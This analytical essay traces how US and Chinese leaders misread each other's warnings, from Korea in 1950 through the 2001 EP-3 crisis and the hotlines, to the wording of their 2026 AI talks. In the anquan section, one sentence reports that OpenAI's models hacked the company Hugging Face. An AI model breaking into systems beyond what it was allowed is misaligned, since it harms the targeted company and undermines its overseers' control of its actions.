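American officials' prior beliefs mattered more. Most of them thought Moscow controlled Beijing's foreign policy. They expected China to enter the war only if the Soviet Union was ready for a world war, and Soviet behaviour suggested it was not. They also thought China had missed its chance. In the summer, Chinese troops might have pushed the UN forces out of their last foothold around the port of Pusan, but by October the North Korean army had collapsed. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said it would be "sheer madness" for China to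 intervene.

Acheson and Truman also assumed that Beijing understood their intentions. Washington said repeatedly that it had no designs on China, and the administration suspended a general who had publicly called for war with the Soviet bloc. But it had also sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, and American aircraft had attacked Manchuria, the part of China next to Korea, apparently by accident. Philip Jessup, a senior American diplomat, wrote on 9 October that the Chinese could reasonably fear an invasion of Manchuria. If they did fear one, American assurances were failing for the reason Schelling gave: the Chinese thought the United States might attack no matter what China did.

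Even if a clearer warning had convinced American leaders that Zhou was serious, it might not have stopped the advance. On 9 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur to keep fighting even if China intervened, as long as he had a "reasonable chance of success". American leaders underestimated the Chinese army, and so the losses they would suffer in fighting it.

### The estimates and the crossing

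Historians place the first large Chinese crossings of the Yalu, the river between China and Korea, between 13 and 19 October. The table compares American estimates of the Chinese forces in Korea with Cohen's figures.

| Date in 1950 | American estimate | Chinese forces in Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 October | CIA: "no convincing indications" that China intended full-scale intervention, and no reliable evidence of its combat units in Korea | First large units begin to cross |
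| 15 October | MacArthur tells Truman that China could get no more than 50,000–60,000 men across | About 120,000 by 20 October |
| Early November | CIA: China mainly wants to protect its border and the power plants on the Yalu. MacArthur's staff: a "serious proximate threat" | About 180,000 |
| 24–25 November | National Intelligence Estimate: no definite sign of a decision to launch a large offensive. MacArthur's staff: about 70,000 men | About 300,000 |
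| 30 November | MacArthur's staff: nearly 210,000 men | About 300,000 |

In late November the Chinese army attacked in full strength, and over the next two months the UN forces retreated some 200 miles.

MacArthur's staff tracked the build-up on the Chinese side of the river fairly well, as it grew from 116,000 regular troops in July to more than 400,000 in early November. They lost track of the troops who entered Korea, because the Chinese marched at night, hid by day and had no radios below regimental level whose signals the Americans could intercept. The staff also expected air power to stop the Chinese as it had stopped the North Koreans. A North Korean division needed over 200 tons of supplies a day, and by early autumn American bombing had cut deliveries to some divisions to a tenth of that. But the Chinese needed fewer supplies and fought differently, attacking at close range at night.

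China's diplomacy and its military plan worked against each other. Zhou's threat would have been more persuasive if the Americans had seen a large and capable army entering Korea, but the commander, Peng Dehuai, needed to hide that army to achieve surprise, and the secrecy helped China win the battle.

The first Chinese attack, which began on 25 October and broke off in early November, may have been another warning. *Washington Deterred*, a paper on the Vietnam War, takes this view. Cohen doubts it, because Peng later wrote that the Chinese had pretended to be weak to make the enemy arrogant and draw him in. Peng had reason to present the withdrawal afterwards as a clever plan, but the Chinese were mobilising their population for a large war at the time. Either way, American commanders concluded that they had beaten the Chinese and that the way to the Yalu was open.

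### Did Mao mean to fight anyway?

China's leaders were still arguing about whether to fight when Zhou spoke to Panikkar. The Politburo met on 4 and 5 October, just after the warning. commonprogram.science's *1950 Meetings* (1950), a compilation on Party meetings, describes "great disagreement", and Peng, who arrived late from Xi'an, found the atmosphere "quite abnormal". Cohen thinks the leaders made their final decision at this meeting. But they returned to the question on 13 October, when Mao reported in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (1950) that they still favoured sending troops, even without Soviet air cover.

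The Americans who called the warning a bluff were therefore wrong about what China would do, but Beijing had probably not yet decided when they made that judgment.

Some historians think that Mao wanted to fight whatever the Americans did at the parallel, and that the warning was mainly meant to make China's entry into the war look justified. Zhou's indifference to Panikkar's deadline fits this view, as does Mao's readiness to enter the war without air cover. So does Peng's aim, which Cohen describes as destroying the UN forces and restoring Communist control of the peninsula, though that aim may have become more ambitious after the decision to fight. The reluctance of Mao's colleagues counts against this view, because Mao would have lost his best argument for persuading them if the Americans had stopped at the parallel.

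If Mao intended to fight regardless, China would have entered the war even if Washington had believed the warning and kept its troops south of the 38th parallel. Nobody can test this, because American troops crossed the parallel.

### Vietnam, 1965 to 1968

By 1965 the United States was bombing North Vietnam and sending ground troops to the South. Chinese leaders feared that American forces would invade the North and, as in Korea, advance towards China's border. This time they started warning Washington before any invasion had begun, and they used several channels.

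On 2 April 1965 Zhou met Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, who was preparing to visit the United States. Zhou later described the request he had made to two visiting Vietnamese communists, in the Wilson Center's *Discussion between Zhou Enlai, Nguyen Van Hieu and Nguyen Thi Binh* (1965). Ayub was to give the Americans four sentences and say that they were the Chinese premier's own opinions. President Johnson then postponed Ayub's visit, and a British diplomat in Beijing carried the message instead. Zhou repeated it to other visitors, including a Zambian minister in August, whose conversation appears in the Wilson Center's *Summary of Zhou Enlai's Talk with E. H. K. Mudenda* (1965). In that version the sentences were:

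- 中国不主动挑起战争: China will not start a war.
- 中国人说话是算数的: The Chinese mean what they say.
- 中国是有准备的: China is prepared.
- 战争一旦打起来是没有界限的: Once war breaks out, it will have no boundaries.

The first sentence is an assurance, which the message to Panikkar lacked. In the May conversation, Zhou supported it by pointing out that China wanted the Americans out of Taiwan but had spent ten years talking to them about it. Those ambassadorial talks, by then held in Warsaw, also gave the two governments a direct channel they had lacked in 1950.

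Beijing also used the press. That April, the magazine Peking Review (1965) translated a *People's Daily* editorial under the title "China's Air Space Is Inviolable!" China sent troops to North Vietnam as well. An article on the military history site HistoryNet reports that 16 anti-aircraft divisions, totaling 150,000 personnel, served there between August 1965 and March 1969. Godwin and Miller note that Beijing deployed its troops openly and that they took casualties fighting American aircraft, which made them better evidence of commitment than an editorial.

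American observers read the statements closely and noted what they left out. In February 1966, *China Says Rusk Wants Big War*, a news report in The Harvard Crimson, noted that a Chinese broadcast had threatened to fight if the war reached the Chinese mainland but had "stopped short" of promising to send troops to Vietnam. Chinese anti-aircraft units had already been in Vietnam for about six months, so the broadcast alone was a poor guide to China's involvement.

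The United States also sent China reassurances. In 1967 President Johnson told Romania's prime minister that he did not want war with China, and that the prime minister could repeat this. *Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* (2009) argues that the two governments, both afraid of a wider war, reached a tacit understanding about limits on the fighting. American ground forces never crossed the 17th parallel into North Vietnam.

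The Americans may have been more cautious than China's position required. Research by Chinese scholars, summarised by HistoryNet, suggests that Mao would have responded only with more military aid if the Americans had invaded just the southern part of North Vietnam, but was prepared to send combat units if they invaded its upper regions or bombed southern China. Zhou's four sentences did not reveal this distinction, and "no boundaries" encouraged the Americans to imagine the worst. A gap remained between what China meant and what Washington understood, but this time it made war less likely.

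Some writers regard that caution as a mistake. One argues in another HistoryNet article that Washington missed an opportunity to threaten a limited invasion in 1965. According to the article, General Vo Nguyen Giap, North Vietnam's best-known commander, told his subordinates to avoid provoking even a small American invasion because he expected to have to face it without China. If Giap was right, China deterred the Americans with a threat its own ally did not count on. But neither Giap nor Johnson could be sure what Mao would do.

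### Language, messenger, belief and timing

Language explains little of the difference between Korea and Vietnam. Washington received a threat it could understand in both cases, and the wording of the 1950 warning seems to have become more explicit as it was relayed. The clearest problem with words comes from 1979, when China's public complaints about the border did not match its main concern, a mismatch that even a perfect translation would have preserved.

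The choice of messenger made some difference. American officials distrusted India, which gave them an easy reason to dismiss Zhou's private warning. In 1965 Beijing sent the same four sentences through several people and backed them with troops, so doubts about any one messenger mattered less. But Washington also dismissed the public warnings of 1950, even though it had their text.

Prior belief seems to be the main reason American officials read similar Chinese warnings differently in 1950 and 1965. In 1950 they thought China was a Soviet satellite with a weak army, and they interpreted each warning accordingly. *The Chinese Intervention in Korea* (O'Shaughnessy, 1985), a US Army captain's thesis on the intelligence, similarly concludes that the warnings arrived but could not overcome fixed ideas about the Chinese Communists. By 1965 the Americans had fought the Chinese army in Korea for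 almost three years, so they had a precedent for taking similar threats from the same premier seriously. A government declaring its first AI threshold would have no such precedent.

Timing and interests also favoured restraint in 1965. Zhou's warning to Panikkar came six days after Truman's order, when stopping would have meant halting a winning army and giving up a united Korea. In Vietnam the Americans had not begun an invasion, and their stated aim of preserving South Vietnam did not require conquering the North. The memory of Korea might have kept them south of the 17th parallel even if Zhou had sent no message.

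## Misreadings from the Taiwan Strait crisis to 2021

In 1950 Zhou Enlai had to warn Washington through an Indian ambassador. The two governments had embassies in each other's capitals from 1979 and a telephone line between their leaders from 1998, but they continued to misread each other. Comparing what one side meant with what the other understood helps explain four episodes between 1995 and 2021, as it did the earlier warnings. Poor translation was not the main problem in any of the four, and in 2001 a loose translation helped.

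### Missiles and carriers, 1995–96

In 1995 Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president, wanted to give a speech at Cornell University, where he had studied. Warren Christopher, the American secretary of state, assured Beijing that Lee would not get a visa, but President Clinton then granted one. Swaine's *Understanding the Historical Record*, a survey of Chinese and American behaviour in crises, attributes the reversal to domestic politics. Lee had strong support in Congress, and Clinton granted the visa to keep Congress from passing a binding resolution that could have weakened the president's control of foreign policy.

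Chinese leaders thought the reversal was deliberate. Relations were already bad, and Swaine draws on a 2004 conference in Beijing where Chinese participants said their leaders had tended to believe the worst about American signals. The leaders concluded, wrongly in Swaine's view, that Washington was testing how much China would tolerate over Taiwan. In the summer of 1995, Beijing recalled its ambassador and fired missiles into the sea near the island. It fired more in March 1996, just before Taiwan's first direct presidential election.

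Beijing wanted the missiles to frighten Taiwan's politicians away from independence. According to the Chinese scholar Niu Jun, it also wanted to make Washington "really realize the seriousness of the issue". It did not intend to attack Taiwan or clash with American forces, and at one stage Jiang Zemin had to argue against a direct confrontation with the United States. American officials could see the missiles but found it hard to learn what Beijing intended, and Chinese diplomats recited memorised talking points. The Americans' main contact was a subordinate official, so they also could not tell whether their own messages reached the top leaders.

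Clinton answered by sending two aircraft carrier groups, partly to show resolve to Beijing and partly to satisfy Congress. The second group never came close to Taiwan, apparently because Washington did not want to damage relations too badly. Swaine finds it unclear whether Beijing understood this restraint. Chinese leaders did notice the second group, and they considered sending two excessive.

A carrier's movements can be as ambiguous as words. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*, a later paper on crisis management, describes a simulation in which American players moved a carrier away from the scene to reduce tension. To the Americans' complete surprise, the Chinese players saw this as escalation, because the carrier was now out of range of Chinese missiles while its aircraft could still reach the fighting.

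The two sides also disagreed about how the crisis ended. Many outside observers concluded that the carriers had forced Beijing to cut its exercises short. The Chinese security analyst Zhang Tuosheng tells it differently in a 2011 article, translated as CSIS's *Research on China’s Behavior in International Military Security Crises*. In this account Washington caused the crisis by breaking a promise, the PLA completed everything it had planned, and the Americans came away with a better sense of how sensitive Taiwan was. The timing is compatible with both stories, since the exercises, the election and the arrival of the carrier *Nimitz* in the western Pacific all came close together. (Zhang Tuosheng has all three ending or arriving on 28 March, although Taiwan voted on the 23rd.)

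Part of the disagreement is conceptual. Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow point out in *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* that both Zhang Tuosheng and Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University count 1996 as a success for crisis management. Zhang calls the method *dou er bu po* (斗而不破), "fighting without breaking". An American official would usually say that the missile firings were the crisis, and that managing it meant getting them to stop.

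Lee won the election despite China's show of force, which weakens the Chinese account of the crisis as a success. Many analysts cited by the Quincy Institute also believe that China's inability to keep the carriers away did much to speed up its military modernisation, and a government satisfied with the outcome would have had less reason to rearm. Both governments could still conclude from 1996 that a show of force had worked and that they might need a bigger one next time.

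Distrust was the main cause of the misreading. The visa resulted from American domestic politics, and a Chinese leadership that trusted Washington more might have recognised it as a concession to Congress. But better understanding would not have removed the conflict over Taiwan. Godwin and Miller report that some Chinese consider the island a core interest for China and only a marginal one for the United States. Anyone who believes this will give less weight to the deployment of an American carrier, even if they understand why it was sent.

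### The Belgrade embassy, 1999

In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed people inside. The US government said it was an accident, but many Chinese still believe it was deliberate.

Beijing had taken Yugoslavia's side and regarded NATO as the aggressor, so Chinese officials were suspicious from the start. The American explanation came slowly. According to the American official Kurt Campbell, whose account Swaine summarises, senior officials were preoccupied with other matters, and the Defense Department was reluctant to share information even in meetings with other departments. NATO rules delayed the release of details. The State Department wanted to convince Beijing that the bombing was a mistake, but the Defense Department showed little enthusiasm for this. Because American forces emphasise precision, a mistake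 is also harder to believe.

A simple calculation shows why the explanation failed. Suppose a slow, muddled account is twice as likely from a government that bombed on purpose as from one that made a mistake. An observer who initially saw a 10 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate should raise that to about 18 per cent, and would still think it was probably an accident. An observer who started at 60 per cent should move to 75 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and end up further apart.

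Wording made matters slightly worse. American officials at first spoke of "regret", and the Quincy Institute paper suggests that by not apologising they missed an early chance to calm the crisis. Tension began to ease only after Clinton apologised on 10 and 13 May and ordered American missions in China to lower their flags to half-mast. Chinese officials also mistook a letter of apology from Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, for Washington's final word.

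The Americans misread Beijing too. Jiang would not take Clinton's call for several days. The Chinese scholar Wu Baiyi explains that officials feared an angry conversation would leave the two presidents at an impasse, but Washington took the silence as a hostile signal. Chinese authorities also let crowds protest outside American diplomatic buildings. The authorities may have hoped to gain leverage in negotiations, or to show that they shared the public's anger. They later curbed the protests because they feared that relations would suffer lasting damage and that the public might turn on the government.

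Zhang Tuosheng says that China opposed the Americans' *cuowu xingwei* (错误行为) while trying to protect the wider relationship. CSIS translates the phrase as "wrongful behavior", but *cuowu* can also mean "mistaken", so the Chinese leaves open whether the embassy bombing was deliberate. According to the article, tensions eased once Washington had apologised many times and paid compensation.

Beijing could not accept that it was an accident, mainly because it did not trust the people who were explaining it. Domestic politics made acceptance harder, since a leader who openly believed the Americans would have looked weak to an angry public. An immediate, perfectly translated apology might have shortened the crisis, but it would not have settled whether the Americans had acted deliberately.

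### "Very sorry", 2001

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3, an aircraft that intercepts electronic signals, collided with a Chinese fighter about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. Such encounters had become dangerously close. ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an oral history from American diplomats, reports that a few days earlier a Chinese pilot had flown close enough for the EP-3's crew to read an email address on a piece of paper in his cockpit. In the 1 April collision, the fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed without clearance at a Chinese air base on Hainan, where the authorities held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

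At first the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get Chinese officials to answer the telephone. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) puts the delay at 12 hours, while *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer* (Morris and Marcrum, 2022) puts it at 24. Many senior Chinese leaders were apparently in the countryside planting trees for a holiday. Two years after a disorganised American response had looked sinister to Beijing, the absence of China's leaders exasperated Washington. Once contact began, Beijing used a version of its warning hierarchy, passing messages through officials of rising rank up to Hu Jintao, then vice-president.

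The main dispute was over an apology. Seattle Times' *How to say 'sorry' in China* (2001) reported that China demanded one, *daoqian* (道歉), within hours of the collision. Three days later Colin Powell, the secretary of state, expressed "regret", which Chinese translators usually render as the much weaker *yihan* (遗憾). According to a Hoover Institution chronology, Powell first said "sorry" on 8 April, about the loss of life. The same day, Vice President Cheney said there was no need to apologise, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said there would be no apology. Chinese participants at the 2004 conference argued that their government's signals had often been much clearer than American ones, and the American statements of 8 April support that argument.

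Prueher and Zhou Wenzhong, an assistant foreign minister, met about twice a day until they had a letter both governments could use. *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (Prueher, 2001) asked the minister to tell the Chinese people and the pilot's family "that we are very sorry for their loss". It also said that the Americans were "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance, but it did not accept blame for the collision. A Bush administration official quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *‘Very Sorry’ Proves to Be Key Phrase* said that adding the word "very" had broken the deadlock.

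English speakers use "sorry" either to admit fault or just to express sympathy, as at a funeral. Chinese has separate expressions for these, so a translator has to choose. The American embassy and the Chinese state media chose differently, as a comparison in Time's *How a U.S. 'Apology' Was 'Found' in Translation* shows. The table lists the main Chinese expressions, roughly in order of how much fault the speaker admits.

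| Chinese | Rough meaning | Use in April 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| *yihan* (遗憾) | Regret | The usual translation of Powell's first statement |
| *wanxi* (惋惜) | Sorrow at a misfortune | US embassy, about the pilot |
| *baoqian* (抱歉) | Sorry | US embassy, about the landing |
| *qianyi* (歉意) | Apology or regret | Chinese media, about both |
| *daoqian* (道歉) | Apology | Beijing's original demand, and state media when describing the letter |

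A senior American diplomat explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Some Chinese Are Reading U.S. Letter for What It Is* (2001) that the negotiators had settled the wording entirely in English, which was unusual. Since there was no agreed Chinese text, Beijing was free to produce its own, which the diplomat said gave the Chinese "a little more wiggle room". This let President Bush tell Americans that the United States had not apologised for the collision, and Jiang tell the Chinese public that it had.

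Neither government had to deceive the other, because both had the English text. The Chinese public was harder to satisfy. The crew was already on its way home when readers who had found the original online told the newspaper that it was a "word game" or that their government was cheating, and an English teacher complained that the Americans should have apologised properly.

Ambiguity helped because the practical part of the bargain was clear: China would release the crew once it had the letter. Nobody's future conduct depended on whether "very sorry" meant *baoqian* or *qianyi*. A deterrent threat leaves much less room for ambiguity, because the other side has to know which action will bring the punishment. Two governments that translate a threat differently may both be content until one does something it thinks is allowed and the other thinks is not.

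The letter also did not address the underlying disagreement over whether foreign military aircraft need permission to operate in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Beijing holds that they do, and Washington disagrees. Zhang Tuosheng credits the settlement to *ren ji fenkai chuli* (人机分开处理), handling the people and the aircraft separately. The crew went home first, and the Defense Department later negotiated the return of the plane. The CSIS translation renders *ren* as "the pilot", which obscures that it refers to the whole crew.

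Domestic politics did the most to prolong this crisis. Conservative commentators pressed Bush to be tough, American officials feared that the public would see the crew as hostages, and Chinese leaders faced an angry public. A mismatch between the two sides' vocabularies then allowed both governments to end the crisis.

### Milley's calls, 2020–21

In October 2020 American intelligence agencies picked up signs that China's leaders feared an attack by the United States. The leaders worried that President Trump would start a military crisis shortly before the election as an "October surprise". On 30 October General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng, the PLA's chief of staff. Milley called again on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol.

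Milley described the calls to a Senate committee the following September, in testimony transcribed by Rev (2021). His message to Li was "We are not going to attack you." Milley was certain that Trump did not intend an attack, and said that the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had ordered the October call. Eight people sat in on that call. CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021) summarises a timeline showing that the two generals had also spoken in December 2019 and April 2020.

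Milley offered an assurance, not a threat, and asked for nothing in return. Chinese leaders who expected an unprovoked attack had a high *q* in the earlier inequality, which Milley tried to lower. More American threats would probably have raised it.

The evidence for this case is one-sided. Outsiders know of the Chinese fear from American intelligence and from what retired officers and scholars passed on in unofficial (Track 2) talks. No Chinese leader has publicly said what Beijing expected or whether Li believed Milley. China took no military action that winter, but nobody can show that it would have without the calls.

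Distrust best explains the Chinese leaders' fear, and American domestic politics added to that distrust. The leaders were trying to work out what a president might do to win an election, and a glossary of deterrence terms could not have helped them. Domestic politics also made it risky for an American officer to reassure China, so the next one in this position may hesitate to call. PBS's *Gen. Milley explains his calls with China over concerns about President Trump* reported that the general was at the centre of a political firestorm over them.

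### The record of the hotlines

In April 1998, the American and Chinese governments announced a secure line between their presidents, modelled on the one Washington and Moscow used dozens of times in the Cold War. They agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008, added video in 2015, and set up a line for cybercrime in 2016. The table, based mainly on Freeman and McFarland, shows what happened to communication when relations were worst.

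| Date | Event | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Embassy bombing | Jiang did not take Clinton's call for several days, and China suspended military contacts |
| 2001 | EP-3 collision | Neither side used the presidential line, and American calls went unanswered for 12 to 24 hours |
| 2016 | Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged American radio messages and then ignored them; apparently nobody used the defence link |
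| 2020 | Chinese fear of an attack | Milley reached Li |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | American defence leaders could not reach their counterparts, and China cancelled three military dialogues |
| 2023 | American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused a call on the defence link |
| 2024 | American arms sales to Taiwan | China's defence minister declined a meeting |

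Military Times' *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024) reported that the minister had refused to meet the Americans a few weeks after Washington approved radars and air defence systems for Taiwan worth up to about $2 billion. China seems to have declined the meeting because of the arms sales, but there is no public evidence that it closed the telephone link over them.

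The table probably makes the channels look worse than they are, because a call that prevents a crisis rarely makes the news. Haenle (2021), in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren’t Talking Much Anymore*, gives an example from his time on the National Security Council staff. After Chinese vessels harassed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* in 2009, direct talks with the Chinese military helped settle the matter. Washington has also broken off contact. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, notes that it suspended military exchanges in 1989 after the Tiananmen crackdown.

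### Why each side sees a hotline differently

American officials think of a hotline as a safety device, meant for times when the atmosphere is bad. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) describes how China refused a Pentagon call after the balloon incident. The Pentagon complained that it had wanted a quick conversation to explain things and ease tension. The Chinese defence ministry replied that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for one.

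Many Chinese officials see a hotline as a seatbelt for someone who drives too fast. If it makes American patrols near China safer, Washington may run more of them. Suppose American aircraft fly 100 patrols a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of a clash that escalates, so one such clash is expected every year. If a good hotline halves the risk per patrol and Washington then flies 200 patrols, the expected number of clashes is still one, and China has twice as many patrols off its coast.

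The argument depends on whether Washington would fly more patrols, and Freeman and McFarland offer no evidence that earlier agreements had this effect. But Beijing could reject a hotline even if the number of patrols stayed the same, because it wants them to stop and the fear of an accident is one of the few things that might discourage them. Haenle reports that some Chinese scholars consider military contacts counterproductive because they reduce the uncertainty that deterrence depends on. The Chinese side therefore prefers to discuss "crisis prevention", by which it means American patrols and arms sales, while the Americans prefer "crisis management". Both phrases are easy to translate, and the governments disagree because they have different interests.

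Chinese organisation also slows communication in a crisis. PLA officers are not allowed to speak to a foreign military until the Party's leaders have approved what they will say, which can take days. A junior official who answered the telephone could be accused of being under foreign influence. Washington may therefore mistake a delay for deliberate silence when Beijing has not yet made a decision.

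Morris and Marcrum go further and argue that Beijing uses silence to stall and gain leverage. Their main evidence is the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, which advises officers to choose carefully how, when and how much information to release, and not to reveal everything. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, since most foreign ministries would give the same advice. But the textbook also recommends military pressure during a crisis, which fits their argument better.

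According to Swaine, the *ji* in *weiji* (危机), the Chinese word for crisis, means a critical moment, and the word suggests a time to be especially careful. Some Americans misread it as a combination of "danger" and "opportunity", and conclude that the Chinese look for gains in a crisis. Johnston (2016), in *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China*, found a large body of Chinese research that broadly accepts the standard principles of crisis management. But in Hsiao and colleagues, Joel Wuthnow doubts that civilian writers such as Zhang Tuosheng reflect the thinking of top PLA commanders.

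The 2020 calls got through when others did not, probably because Beijing badly wanted the information. In 2023, Washington was the side that wanted to talk. If this pattern holds, a hotline will work better when the Chinese side is frightened than when it is angry, though one success is weak evidence. Freeman and McFarland relay a proposal for a text-based line that would let a junior officer acknowledge a message without replying to it. This would suit the Chinese chain of command better than a telephone, and the channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in 2026 could work the same way.

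## The words used in US–Chinese talks on AI

In 2026, the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI each time, and each government afterwards described the results in its own words. Neither publicly declared an AI threshold. To declare one, a government would need words for safety, stability, control and superintelligence, which the two governments already use differently.

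In May, the two governments described their talks on AI differently. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry had announced a "dialogue between the two governments" on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of talks on "AI protocols", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A protocol is usually a set of rules, and a dialogue can end without producing any.

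### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government instead published its own list of results.

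The table compares the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) with the Chinese list, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The American wording comes from ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

| Point | White House | Xinhua's Chinese text |
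|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话, China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | "established" | 同意建立, agreed to establish |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | 人工智能相关风险和惠益, risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | 今年11月, in November this year |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | 人工智能事件, AI incidents |
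| Name of the technology | Both sides will call it "super intelligence" | No such point |

The two lists agree on most of the substance, which includes talks about risks and benefits, another round of talks in the autumn, and a channel for incidents. The Chinese government did not soften its text for foreign readers, since its English version matches the Chinese one.

But neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese list uses *shijian* (事件), which can mean any event, deliberate or not. A narrower word, *shigu* (事故), would have limited the channel to accidents. Neither text specifies whether a government should report a cyberattack that it ordered, or one that it suspects the other of ordering.

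Suppose China has 20 AI incidents in a year. Chinese officials think 12 of them worth reporting, American officials would want to hear about 10, and only 6 are on both lists. Beijing reports all 12 in good faith. Washington receives 6 reports it wanted and 6 it considers irrelevant, and its intelligence agencies later discover the other 4 incidents it wanted to hear about. By Washington's count, Beijing has hidden 40 per cent of what it should have reported. The same misunderstanding could happen in either direction whenever two governments use a reporting channel without agreeing what it is for.

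The two sides also classify the talks differently. Bessent described the channel as a matter of national security, while Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the New York meeting as part of trade consultations. A Chinese official could therefore expect to discuss American export controls on advanced chips, which *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) lists among the things Xi most wanted Washington to loosen. An American official could think chips were irrelevant to a warning system. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping export controls out of the talks. Beijing may not want to leave them out, and different wording would not change that.

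### "Super intelligence"

Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human abilities. President Trump uses "super intelligence" (SI) as a new name for AI in general because he dislikes the existing one. The White House's use of SI therefore includes existing systems, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

According to the White House, China agreed to use the term. Xinhua's list does not mention this agreement and uses *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), the ordinary Chinese term for AI, throughout. An American official could think Beijing had accepted the new name, while a Chinese official could think Beijing had merely let Trump use it.

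According to *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能). This is a literal translation of "super intelligence", but it is also a normal Chinese term for AI that could surpass humanity. A Chinese reader who didn't know about Trump's preference for the term could conclude that he had offered to help build such AI. Xinhua's official English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), omits the proposal.

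The label would cause more trouble in a threat. MAIM's supporters want states to deter each other from racing to superintelligence in the researchers' sense. If an American president warned China against developing "super intelligence", Chinese officials would have to guess whether he meant a future system or the work of every AI company in China. They would probably reject the second reading as absurd, but they might then dismiss the warning as rhetoric. A drafter could easily avoid this problem by describing the forbidden activity instead of using the label.

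### Anquan

English speakers usually distinguish safety from security. In *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, Li explains that security generally concerns deliberate attacks, while safety concerns accidents and natural disasters. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers protection from harm of either kind, whatever the cause. Li thinks this broad meaning reflects a belief that the two kinds of danger are often entangled and that governments should deal with them together. When China's new national security council first met in April 2014, it announced 11 security issues to address, and most were not military.

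In Shenzhen, Xi called on the two countries to guard against *rengong zhineng anquan fengxian* (人工智能安全风险). Xinhua translated this as "safety risks". The same day, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) used "safety" in its headline and "security risks" in the sentence below it. Both translations are defensible because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The September channel has a similar problem in English. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called it a "safety channel", although Bessent had proposed it for national security incidents.

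An American official who reads "safety risks" will probably think of systems that fail or escape control, while a Chinese official could have much more in mind. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, published in English by CSIS, researchers at Tsinghua University argued that the most useful subjects for the AI talks Xi and President Biden agreed to in 2023 would be matters of "non-traditional security", including the problems AI creates for governing society and the use of AI against crime and terrorism. Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Beijing also judges AI by whether it endangers the Party's rule.

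Suppose an American chatbot begins telling users in China how to organise protests. A Chinese official could regard this as an *anquan* incident and report it through the new channel. The American official receiving the report would probably see it as a complaint about free speech. A better translation would clarify Beijing's request, but Washington would still refuse it.

However, the broad Chinese word *anquan* has an advantage. In the summer of 2026, according to Roytburg, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a safety failure for OpenAI and a security breach for Hugging Face. *Anquan* covers both, but an American official who assigned accidents to one office and attacks to another might not know which should handle the incident. As AI systems act more independently, English speakers may find the distinction between safety and security less useful.

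Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy writes that the two countries are starting to agree on the importance of AI *anquan*. In an essay for *Foreign Policy*, which her centre published in Chinese as *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), she cites warnings from the heads of AI laboratories in both countries about the approach of artificial general intelligence. Those executives seem to share a worry about powerful systems. It is less clear that the two governments share it, because a government can endorse AI *anquan* while thinking mainly of crime, censorship or foreign spies.

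### Human control

Both governments have endorsed human control of AI, or something close to it, but the table shows differences in what each endorsed. The 2024 and September 2026 readouts are as Lonergan quotes them.

| Date | Source | What people should do | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | American readout of a Biden–Xi meeting | "maintain human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
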